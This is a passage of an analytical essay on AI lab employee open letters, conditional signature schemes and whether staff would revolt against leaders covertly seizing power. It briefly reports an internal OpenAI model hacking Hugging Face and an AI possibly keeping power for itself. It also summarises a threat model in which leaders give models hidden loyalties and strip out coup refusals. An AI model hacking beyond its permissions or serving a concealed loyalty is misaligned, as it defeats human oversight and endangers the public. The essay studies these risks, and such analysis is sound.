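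Outsiders also have to trust the organisers that anonymous signatures are real, so even a few errors give a company grounds for doubting the rest. Keeping the signers' data would let an independent auditor check the signatures later, but deleting it protects signers if someone hacks the organisers or takes them to court. The organisers chose to delete it, which makes sense for a letter whose signers mostly needed to convince one another.

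### Knowing where staff stand, but not leaders

A more basic problem was that the letter's signers didn't control the contracts. They wanted to stop the Pentagon from playing one company off against the other, but the companies' leaders would be signing the deals. A Google engineer who read the list learned that 93 people at OpenAI supported Anthropic's limits, but not what Sam Altman would agree to.

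Altman seemed to settle the matter that Friday. In a memo that Axios obtained and Engadget described, he told employees that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. He also told them that OpenAI was working on its own Pentagon contract with the same limits, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI staff who signed after that were asking for something their chief executive had already promised, which made signing safer but also weaker evidence that they would oppose him.

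The leaders did divide. OpenAI made its deal, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", according to Fortune. In April, Google signed on terms that Alex Turner considered even weaker than OpenAI's. By May, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, Fortune (2026) reported.

More than 100 of Google's AI staff had tried a more direct route by writing to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. The Decoder reports that they asked for the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Unlike the 93 people at OpenAI, Dean had some influence over Google's decision, but he couldn't bind the company either.

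Common knowledge among staff could have changed the outcome only if staff had a threat that depended on it. If 500 researchers across the two companies had known that they would all refuse to work on an unrestricted contract, the leaders of both would have faced the same refusal at the same time. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" showed that they agreed with one another, but they did not commit to refusing such work.

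### Broad wording and support from the top

Five months later, organisers made a letter safe to sign in the opposite way, by writing one that the companies' leaders could support. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, had 1,134 signers at launch, and the total later passed 1,300. According to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

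The wording helped because people could sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was necessary. The signers asked for tools to pace automated AI research but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The timing probably helped too. An internal OpenAI model had recently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and for two months the Trump administration had been restricting advanced models with few clear rules, according to Fortune (2026). Both staff and executives had reasons to want something more orderly.

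thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from the evening of publication, which divides the signatures by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google's AI staff | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Staff totals from LinkedIn are rough, but the differences are large. The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed too. It was lower at OpenAI, which endorsed the letter, though Altman wasn't among the prominent signers, and lowest at Google, which isn't among the companies reported to have endorsed it. Executives' approval may have encouraged people to sign. Anthropic also attracts people who worry about the speed of AI development, and the organisers may have had more friends there.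 The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people at all the companies.

More than 90% of Anthropic's employees didn't sign a letter that their chief executive had signed and their company supported. Fear of punishment can't explain that. Some disagreed, and others presumably never saw the letter, meant to sign later or don't sign letters. So when only 1% of a company signs something risky, it doesn't follow that the other 99% were afraid.

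The two letters of 2026 also show that the number of signatures depends on more than how safe a letter is to sign. At OpenAI, nearly four times as many people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the safer letter, as had signed "We Will Not Be Divided" by its third day. But at Google, 199 people signed the safer letter and 573 signed the riskier one. The Google counts aren't quite comparable, because the February letter was open to everyone at the company and the July count covers its AI staff. Still, military work had been a cause at Google since 2018, and people may take a bigger risk for something they care about more.

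### What an endorsed letter can't show

When leaders support a letter, staff face no penalty for signing and may even benefit slightly. More of them sign as a result, but the letter is less informative about whether they would ever oppose those leaders.

A nervous employee looking for allies can learn much more from a letter that the leaders dislike than from one they endorse, even if fewer people sign it. Suppose that 100 of a lab's 1,000 employees would openly oppose the leadership over something serious. If 10% of all staff sign an endorsed letter, regardless of their willingness to rebel, only ten of its 100 signers would be potential rebels. If half of the potential rebels and 1% of everyone else sign a letter that the leaders dislike, it would have 59 signers, of whom 50 (85%) would be potential rebels.

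The OpenAI employees who criticised Greg Brockman's political donations were objecting to the actions of their own president. Lovely reports that in June 2026 the company's chief strategy officer previewed a blog post on its approach to AI policy for staff. Objections raised in a setting like that are better evidence of independence than signatures on a letter the company supports, even if fewer employees object.

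*Pacing the Frontier* did make it common knowledge that many AI researchers worry about the pace of AI development. Before July, a researcher with that worry might have thought that few people at rival labs shared it. Afterwards, researchers all knew that more than a thousand people did, including some of the most senior in the field, and that everybody else knew it too. If staff later object to a particular decision on those grounds, they won't have to establish that the worry is respectable.

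Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, thought the letter's wording was too weak. In comments that thezvi quotes, he called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but said it understated the danger. The signers had written that a better future "is not guaranteed", which Soares considered a strange way to describe a possible catastrophe. He argued that if engineers disagreed as sharply about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. He also suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean the recent hacking incident, while many signers meant that AI might replace humanity.

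thezvi agreed that the opening was too soft but defended the ambiguity as deliberate. A blunter letter would have had fewer signers and fewer important ones, and in thezvi's view this one struck about the best available balance between saying more and getting more people to sign.

That is probably right if the aim was to influence the government. If the aim is for colleagues to learn what one another think, Soares has a point. Chwe observes that for a message to become common knowledge, everyone must receive it and also know how the others understand it. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", and another wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping". Their signatures alone don't show this disagreement, but both remarks are public because signers could add their own statements. Allowing such statements is an easy way to keep a letter's wording broad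 and still let people show where they stand.

### Signatures that count only if enough others sign

Anonymity and endorsement both make it safe to sign by weakening the signature. A conditional signature avoids this by staying hidden until a set number of people have signed, when all the names appear together.

Economists call the general idea an assurance contract. Each person promises to contribute only if enough others do. Crowdfunding often works this way, with backers paying only if a project reaches its target.

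Suppose 200 people at a lab would sign a letter if 150 others did, and nobody else would sign. An ordinary letter gets no signatures, because nobody will go first. An anonymous survey might reveal that 200 people object, but each would still have to trust 150 others to act. Now suppose an organiser collects names privately and promises to publish them only once there are 151. Anyone who signs knows that their name will appear beside at least 150 others or not at all. All 200 can therefore sign safely without knowing what anyone else thinks.

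The letter could work with any release point from 151 to 200 signatures. At 150, nobody would sign because each signer could end up with only 149 co-signers, and at 201 the names would never appear. The higher the release point, the fewer people can be on holiday or never see the message. At 151, the letter succeeds even if 49 of the 200 miss it.

When thresholds differ, let N(x) be the number of people with a threshold of x or less. A conditional letter with release point R can succeed if

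N(R − 1) ≥ R.

Macy and Evtushenko's test for an ordinary letter is much harder to pass, because more than L people must have a threshold of L or less at every number L along the way. A conditional letter has to meet that condition at only one number, R − 1, to be published, so gaps in the thresholds below that number don't stop it. In the lab of 1,000 where management dismissed five of the ten unconditional signers, the ordinary letter stalled at five names because the next 30 people had thresholds between 6 and 10. With a conditional letter and a release point of 11, all 35 could have signed.

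Organisers can get some of this benefit without a formal rule by collecting signatures before they publish, so that early signers don't have to appear alone on a public list. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared with over 1,100 names, and OpenAI's 2023 staff letter with about 500. But unless the organisers have promised a minimum number of signatures, early signers depend on them to judge when to publish.

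### What information escrows add

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) develops a similar idea for accusations of sexual harassment. A victim may fear that nobody will believe a lone accuser, even if others have suffered the same thing. Economists call this the penguin problem, after hungry penguins that each fear a killer whale will eat whichever dives first. Under the proposal, the victim gives the accusation to a trusted intermediary, called an escrow agent. The agent passes it to the authorities only after receiving a set number of accusations against the same person.

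An escrow also helps people who aren't sure that what they saw was wrong. Someone who makes a deposit doesn't know whether anyone else has, so the accusations are independent unless people have colluded. The same would apply to researchers deciding whether their company is hiding a danger. If three of them sign in public one after another, each with a private clue that is right two-thirds of the time, the third will follow the first two regardless of their own clue. Because of this informational cascade, the third signature adds no evidence, and the odds of danger are four to one. If they sign without seeing each other's choices, each signature reflects a separate clue, and the odds are eight to one.

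Ayres and Unkovic simulated professors who harass between one and four students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain first and 20% of the rest would follow someone else's complaint. When they added an escrow that released accusations in pairs, 15% of the victims who would have kept silent deposited an accusation, and 5% of those who would have complained directly used the escrow instead. The average chance of an investigation rose from 27.3% to 31.2%. It rose from 34.4% to 40.7% for professors with four victims, but fell from 10% to 9.5% for those with one.

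These inputs came from informally asking professors and students what they thought was likely, and Ayres and Unkovic call such estimates speculative. The simulation shows how an escrow could help or hurt, but not how much it would in practice. On average, 74% of the simulated deposits never left the escrow. A conditional staff letter has the same weakness if it draws in people who would otherwise have signed openly. If ten such researchers leave their names with an organiser and the total never reaches 151, their colleagues will see no names instead of ten. Ayres and Unkovic would partly solve this by letting depositors go ahead alone at any time.

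When they wrote, nobody had put an escrow for accusations into practice, but other kinds had produced mixed results. At Yale in 2004, 773 students named people they would like to date, and a computer revealed only the mutual choices, finding 856 matches. Nebraska let people in lawsuits submit settlement offers in a similar way, but 252 offers settled only one case. An escrow reveals agreement that already exists, and the opposing sides in Nebraska evidently had little.

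### How conditional letters can fail

A leak is especially dangerous before the letter is public, because the escrow agent already has to know who has signed. Management would get a list of the people most willing to act while there were still too few of them to be safe. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" could delete the details of anonymous signers, but someone who plans to publish names later has to keep them. The company has less power over an agent from outside, and if the list is split among several people, no one of them can leak all of it. Ayres and Unkovic mention a 1998 patent application for a network of dispersed agents who would hold a whistleblower's information, like a "hidden choir", until it was time to release it.

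Secrecy does have one advantage over an open pact. Turner feared that Google could break up a group of five researchers by offering one of them a large bonus. If the names were held in escrow, management wouldn't know whom to approach until all five had gone public.

Employees loyal to management could also sign in bad faith, and checking that signers work at the company wouldn't catch them. Suppose a letter is published once it has 151 signatures, and 31 false signers join 120 sincere ones. The 31 then disown the letter, leaving each sincere signer exposed with only 119 others. An organiser who fears up to k false signatures can raise the threshold to 151 + k. If there are 200 sincere signers, they can reach that threshold on their own for any k up to 49. Above that, the false signers could block publication by not signing.

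A conditional letter that fails may leave the organisers worse off. If they announce a target of 151 and a deadline, and the deadline passes without any names appearing, everyone learns that fewer than 151 people signed, and knows that everyone else has learned it too. People who were ready to join may then decide that their colleagues don't care, even if the letter failed because half the company never saw it.

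Organisers can limit the damage by keeping the target, the deadline and the running total within a small circle, but signers at least need to know the target to judge whether it is high enough to protect them. Hiding the running total is easier, and it also stops management from learning how close the letter is to its target. However, it hides the total from anyone who would have been encouraged by 140 signatures out of 151.

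## Whether staff would revolt against a covert seizure of power by their own leaders

The organisers of every staff letter so far had something to point to, such as a dismissed chief executive, a contract or a climate policy. Leaders secretly trying to take control of their company or a state would try not to give staff anything like that. They might also need far fewer people than earlier plotters.

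### Plotters who need fewer people

In the April 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy the ministries, officials have to keep working for the new rulers, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI systems that could do this work would remove that check, because a leader would no longer have to persuade anyone.

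A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone with access to training could give models a hidden loyalty that would remain after governments and armies began using them. A small group could keep for itself the models best at hacking, planning or designing weapons. The chief executive of a leading lab is better placed than almost anyone to do these things.

Ordinary coups depend heavily on what people expect of one another. Tom Davidson explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025) that a coup becomes credible once everyone sees that nobody is opposing it. This cascade favours the plotters because each person who keeps quiet makes resistance look more dangerous to the next. If nobody at a lab objected for a week, that would help its leaders in the same way.

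Critics of the paper reply that a leader who relied on AI systems to seize power would have to trust them completely. Few humans would be left to check the systems, and one with its own aims might keep the power for itself. A cautious leader might therefore involve more people than the paper assumes.

A lab can also train its models to refuse to help with a coup, as reluctant soldiers used to. Davidson and colleagues recommend this. But leaders who control training could try to remove the refusal, and it would again be up to engineers to notice and object.

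Hadshar has since described how power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In this scenario, a small elite gradually gains control of the most capable AI. Elections and strikes continue but stop having much effect, because the largest projects no longer need human workers. Staff who are waiting for a dramatic event before they revolt might never see one.

### Seeing the same thing at the same time

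All of OpenAI's staff learned on the same afternoon that the board had dismissed Altman. In a covert power grab, staff would not all find out at once unless somebody slipped up. Leaders could monitor staff, split the work into small tasks and escalate slowly to help keep it hidden, so most employees would know a fragment at best.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the company's leaders are planning to seize power. The engineer then learns that only three people can read the logs of the company's best model, which is 20 times as likely if the leaders are planning this as if they aren't. The chance is now about 2%, enough to make someone uneasy but hardly enough to resign over. Two colleagues have each found a different clue of the same strength and are also at 2%. If the clues are independent and the three of them share what they know, the chance rises to 89%.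 But that means asking each other about work they aren't supposed to discuss.

Employees who had all the facts might still disagree about what their leaders intended. A lab's leaders might restrict a dangerous model to a handful of people, hide the project from most staff and work closely with a defence ministry either to protect the public or to prepare to seize power.

Leaders could also admit part of the truth and defend it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that researchers at the labs see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A chief executive could make the same argument about power, that someone is bound to control this technology and the alternatives are worse. This would probably convince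 some staff, who would then knowingly help with the seizure.

### Who would go first

Coxon's resignation is good evidence that labs employ people who are willing to go first. He left two months before his shares would have started to vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him within a day or so. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, did too, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). All three still worked at Anthropic at the time.

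However, they were endorsing a fear that their bosses partly shared. Coxon wrote that he had heard executives express it in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that days later Amodei himself called on the industry to slow down. Accusing your own chief executive of plotting to seize power takes much more nerve.

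The people who would revolt first also have to be working at the lab when a revolt is needed. *Do you work at an AI lab?*, an appeal for lab staff to quit, drew a reply from someone who thought AI more likely than not to kill everyone but still argued for staying. They reasoned that concerned staff would then be there when many employees tried to persuade their bosses to pause. The threshold model gives this argument some support, since a revolt needs unconditional signers to start it. But staff who wait years for the right moment may come to see things the company's way.

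The first employees to speak out would have less protection than the OpenAI staff who signed the 2023 letter. Many of the managers who could have punished those signers had also signed, whereas in a covert power grab the top managers would be the accused. The danger could also grow as the attempt went on, in which case staff would be safest at the beginning, when they had the least evidence. Under the formula 1 − v/C, an employee who values speaking out at v = 40 and faces a penalty of C = 100 will sign once 60% of colleagues have. If the leaders gain enough influence over the police or the courts to raise the penalty to 400, the same employee waits for 90%. Growing evidence would raise v too, but v would have to quadruple to bring the threshold back to 60%.

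Outsiders would have reasons to make the staff an offer. Rival labs would want the researchers, investors would want to protect their money, and a government that felt threatened might offer immunity. But nobody can publicly offer jobs to people whose grievance is still secret. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff after a weekend of headlines about the company.

Staff might also run out of time, because leaders could prepare for two years and need only a weekend for the part that anyone can see. In the imaginary lab of 1,000 employees, the letter took six rounds to reach 950 names. Six rounds take half a day if people check the list every two hours, but nearly a week if news passes between teams once a day.

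### When only 150 people know

Suppose that a random 150 of the lab's 1,000 employees know about a secret project. On average, one or two of the lab's ten unconditional signers will know about it. The chance that none of the ten knows is about 0.85¹⁰, or one in five.

In the other four cases out of five, somebody objects. The outcome then depends on whether people's thresholds are counts or shares. If they are counts, the protest will usually stall at one or two names. Even if ten people somehow signed, only about six of the 150 would find ten names enough to sign, and only about 18 would find 40 enough. Most of the employees who kept the protest growing in the original example don't know there is anything to protest. A conditional letter is unlikely to help, because it can get past a gap in thresholds but can't make up for missing people.

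If thresholds are instead shares of those who know, the protest can spread much as it would in the whole lab. One or two signatures are about 1% of 150 people, enough to bring the total to about six. It then rises to about 18, 45, 105 and finally 142. The protest could still fail by chance early on, when its spread depends on two or three people.

On a secret project, employees seem more likely to decide whether to revolt based on the number of objectors than on their share of the group. To act on a share, employees have to know how many people are in on the secret, which they won't if the leaders have hidden it well. An engineer who has heard two colleagues object can't tell whether that is two people out of ten or two out of 500. Shares make more sense for someone on a small team who can ask everyone and mainly wants to know whether others read the evidence the same way.

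Leaders would also choose the 150 selectively. If screening cut each unconditional signer's chance of joining the project from 15% to 3%, the chance that none of them would be on it would rise from 20% to nearly 75%.

However, the one or two people on the project who are willing to sign alone could tell the 850 staff who don't know about it, instead of writing a letter to the rest of the 150. All ten unconditional signers could then act, and if colleagues believed the story, the protest could again grow to 950 as others followed them. Leaking a secret is riskier than signing a letter, but even if each unconditional signer on the project had only a 50% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one would do so is still about 54% when the 150 are chosen at random.

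AI would therefore help the leaders greatly if it let them keep the group small. With 20 people on the project, the chance that at least one unconditional signer knows about it falls from about 80% to 18%, even if the leaders don't screen them.

### How automation changes staff leverage

Labs are automating research quickly. Anthropic estimates that its AI model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

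OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) breaks down the results by how long each task would take a person.

| Task length for a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
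| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures don't measure how many people a lab could do without. Somebody still has to choose the tasks and deal with the ones that agents fail, and OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). But success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and a plotter who can wait will care about that trend.

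The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. People who monitor training runs might notice someone giving a model a hidden loyalty, but agents can already do much of that monitoring. Leaders who wanted to run a model secretly on a large scale would probably still need skilled engineers, who would be witnesses.

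Automation can also make the people who remain more important. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If machines did a share a of the work instantly, the whole would go

1/(1 − a)

times as fast. With 26% of the work automated, that is about 1.35 times as fast. With 90% it is ten times as fast, and the people doing the last tenth set the pace for everything else. At Anthropic, human review of code had already become the bottleneck by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If ten reviewers approve as much work as 1,000 engineers used to produce, one reviewer who refuses holds up the equivalent of 100 engineers.

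That leverage lasts only as long as leaders can't skip human review, and a chief executive in a hurry could drop it and put up with more mistakes. Researchers who know what to try next are harder to replace, though perhaps not for long. The Next Web also describes an Anthropic test of difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about what to do next 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

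A small group is also easier to select, reward and watch. Suppose each employee has a 5% chance of refusing to go along with a power grab. If the leaders depend on ten irreplaceable people, there is about a 40% chance that at least one refuses, which could stop the attempt. If they depend on 1,000 replaceable people, about 50 refuse and the work goes on. But leaders might be able to find ten people who each have only a 0.5% chance of refusing, which would cut the chance of any refusal to about 5%, and they could never vet 1,000 people that carefully.

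The threat of mass resignation is serious for now, because people lead most of the research even at Anthropic. It will probably weaken as people lead less of it. The few staff who remain may each have more power than a researcher has today, but leaders planning a seizure of power will have chosen them with that plan in mind.

Staff may have more effect by refusing to work than by signing a letter. Pinckney and Trilling (2024) studied what people inside institutions did when elected governments were eroding democracy, and found that refusing to cooperate succeeded 67% of the time and verbal protest 33%. The study covered few cases, shows only a correlation, and may not apply to AI labs. A company can also move someone who refuses to a comfortable but unimportant job, which leaves colleagues no dismissal to protest.

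### What leaders could do to stop a revolt

Leaders have fewer people to satisfy if they make a concession early. In the lab of 1,000, 80 more people are ready to sign when the letter has 40 names, so a promise to review the project has to satisfy only those 80. At 300 names, it would have to satisfy 400. A concession can backfire, as the Shah's may have done. But leaders with a secret project have an unusual advantage, because they can announce that they have stopped it and carry on with a smaller group, and staff who can't inspect the project won't know.

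Leaders could also dismiss the first people to object. They could use a breach of confidentiality as the excuse, because anyone who raises the alarm has probably discussed confidential work. If leaders act before the objection spreads, most colleagues will never learn of it. An open dismissal is riskier because the whole company would see it and could react.

Organising a loyal counter-letter would mislead staff about how many of their colleagues have doubts. Suppose half of the 1,000 employees have doubts, and managers ask everyone to sign a statement of confidence in the chief executive. The 500 without doubts sign, and so do 400 of the doubters, because refusing would be noticeable. Everyone now sees 90% support, although the real figure is 50%. The 400 doubters who signed will also find it awkward to sign a protest a month later.

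The tactic may backfire by making employees wonder why the chief executive suddenly needs a statement of confidence. If the names are public, the 100 people who refused can also identify one another, which may be the hardest part of organising against the leadership.

### What could still start one late

A leak to a journalist could turn scattered suspicions into common knowledge in a morning. A leaked document would do this more effectively than an anonymous quotation, because staff could judge it for themselves.

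A resignation could also do this, but it is hard to predict which ones will get attention. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. According to Lichtenberg, Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. He attributes much of the difference to timing, since the public had turned against AI data centres by September 2026. Inside a lab, the effect would probably depend more on whether the person leaving was senior enough to have seen the evidence.

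Court filings are harder to dismiss as gossip because they can include internal documents and sworn statements. But they are slow, and the testimony about OpenAI's crisis came years too late to affect it. A lawsuit would do little to stop a power grab in progress unless it revealed something important in its first few days.

Outside evaluators might notice something sooner. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could tell the public that the company had redacted this evidence, but not what it was. The review was about the speed of AI research, so it wouldn't necessarily have uncovered a plot. Still,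 an employee with a worrying clue would have had an outsider to talk to.

Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams and have them report incidents, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This would protect against a power grab only if leaders couldn't limit what the evaluators saw or end the arrangement at will.

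### The case for optimism

Lab staff can move fast. In 2023, about 500 people at OpenAI signed a letter overnight. Staff have also organised across labs, as Google and OpenAI employees did in February 2026, so a warning could reach people the plotters can't fire. Many have friends among former colleagues now at other labs, in government or in journalism. When Coxon resigned, politicians in the US and Britain responded within about 48 hours.

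Staff should also unite more easily against a power grab than against a military contract. Reasonable colleagues disagree about whether Google should work for the Pentagon, but very few would want their chief executive to rule a country. Staff would also have a selfish reason to resist, because a failed attempt could destroy the company and the value of everyone's shares. Investors, rival labs and the government would have strong reasons to take the staff's side.

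Secrets are also hard to keep at these companies. Journalists have repeatedly obtained internal memos and Slack messages, sometimes on the day they were sent. A plot that needed months of work from even a few dozen people would have to stay secret through all their doubts, quarrels and resignations.

Preference falsification could work against the leaders too. An engineer who hides misgivings from colleagues also hides them from the chief executive, who then can't be sure which of the 150 would go to a journalist. Leaders who remembered how badly Sutskever misjudged OpenAI's staff might decide not to attempt a power grab. The possibility of a revolt would then have deterred them without anyone signing anything, and outsiders would never know it had.

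This is a good case for expecting a large revolt if the plot comes out while the company still needs its staff. The case is much weaker while the plot is secret, because the fast protests all followed an announcement or a news report, and an organisation that leaks often may still keep a secret known to only 20 people. The threat of revolt also deters leaders less as they need fewer people.

### Revolts against the wrong target

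Staff who are quick to revolt will sometimes be wrong, because labs have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as keeping a dangerous model away from spies. Suppose one in 100 secret projects is a power grab, and staff would revolt against 80% of the power grabs and 5% of the legitimate projects. Out of 10,000 secret projects, they would revolt against 80 power grabs and 495 legitimate projects, so only about one revolt in seven would be justified.

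Staff who join a revolt may be right or wrong, however many of them join. Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call it an availability cascade when a belief becomes more plausible to people because they keep hearing it. Lichtenberg points out that such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

A mistaken revolt could even protect a power grab. If a board discovered that its chief executive was trying to seize power, it might have to dismiss them quickly, without publishing its evidence. Staff would see a popular leader removed without a proper explanation, much as they did in November 2023. The chief executive's allies could then organise a letter demanding the chief executive's return, and hundreds of staff who would be horrified by the truth might sign it.

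One could argue that false alarms are worth it, since a successful power grab might be permanent. Let p be the chance that the suspicion is right, L the harm a power grab would do and D the harm of a mistaken revolt. If a revolt would certainly succeed, it is worth it when

p > D/(D + L).

If L is 100 times D, staff should revolt once the probability of a covert seizure reaches about 1%. But employees who followed this rule literally would threaten to quit over almost any rumour, and anyone with a grudge against the leadership could provoke these threats. After a few false alarms, colleagues would stop listening.

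Staff could avoid much of this by asking first for something that does little harm if they are wrong. They could demand that an independent investigator examine the project, or the board's reasons for a dismissal, and report to everyone. An innocent chief executive has far less to fear from this than from a demand to resign, so a refusal would be some evidence of guilt. A guilty chief executive might agree and then stall, so the signers could add that they will stop work on the project until the investigator reports.
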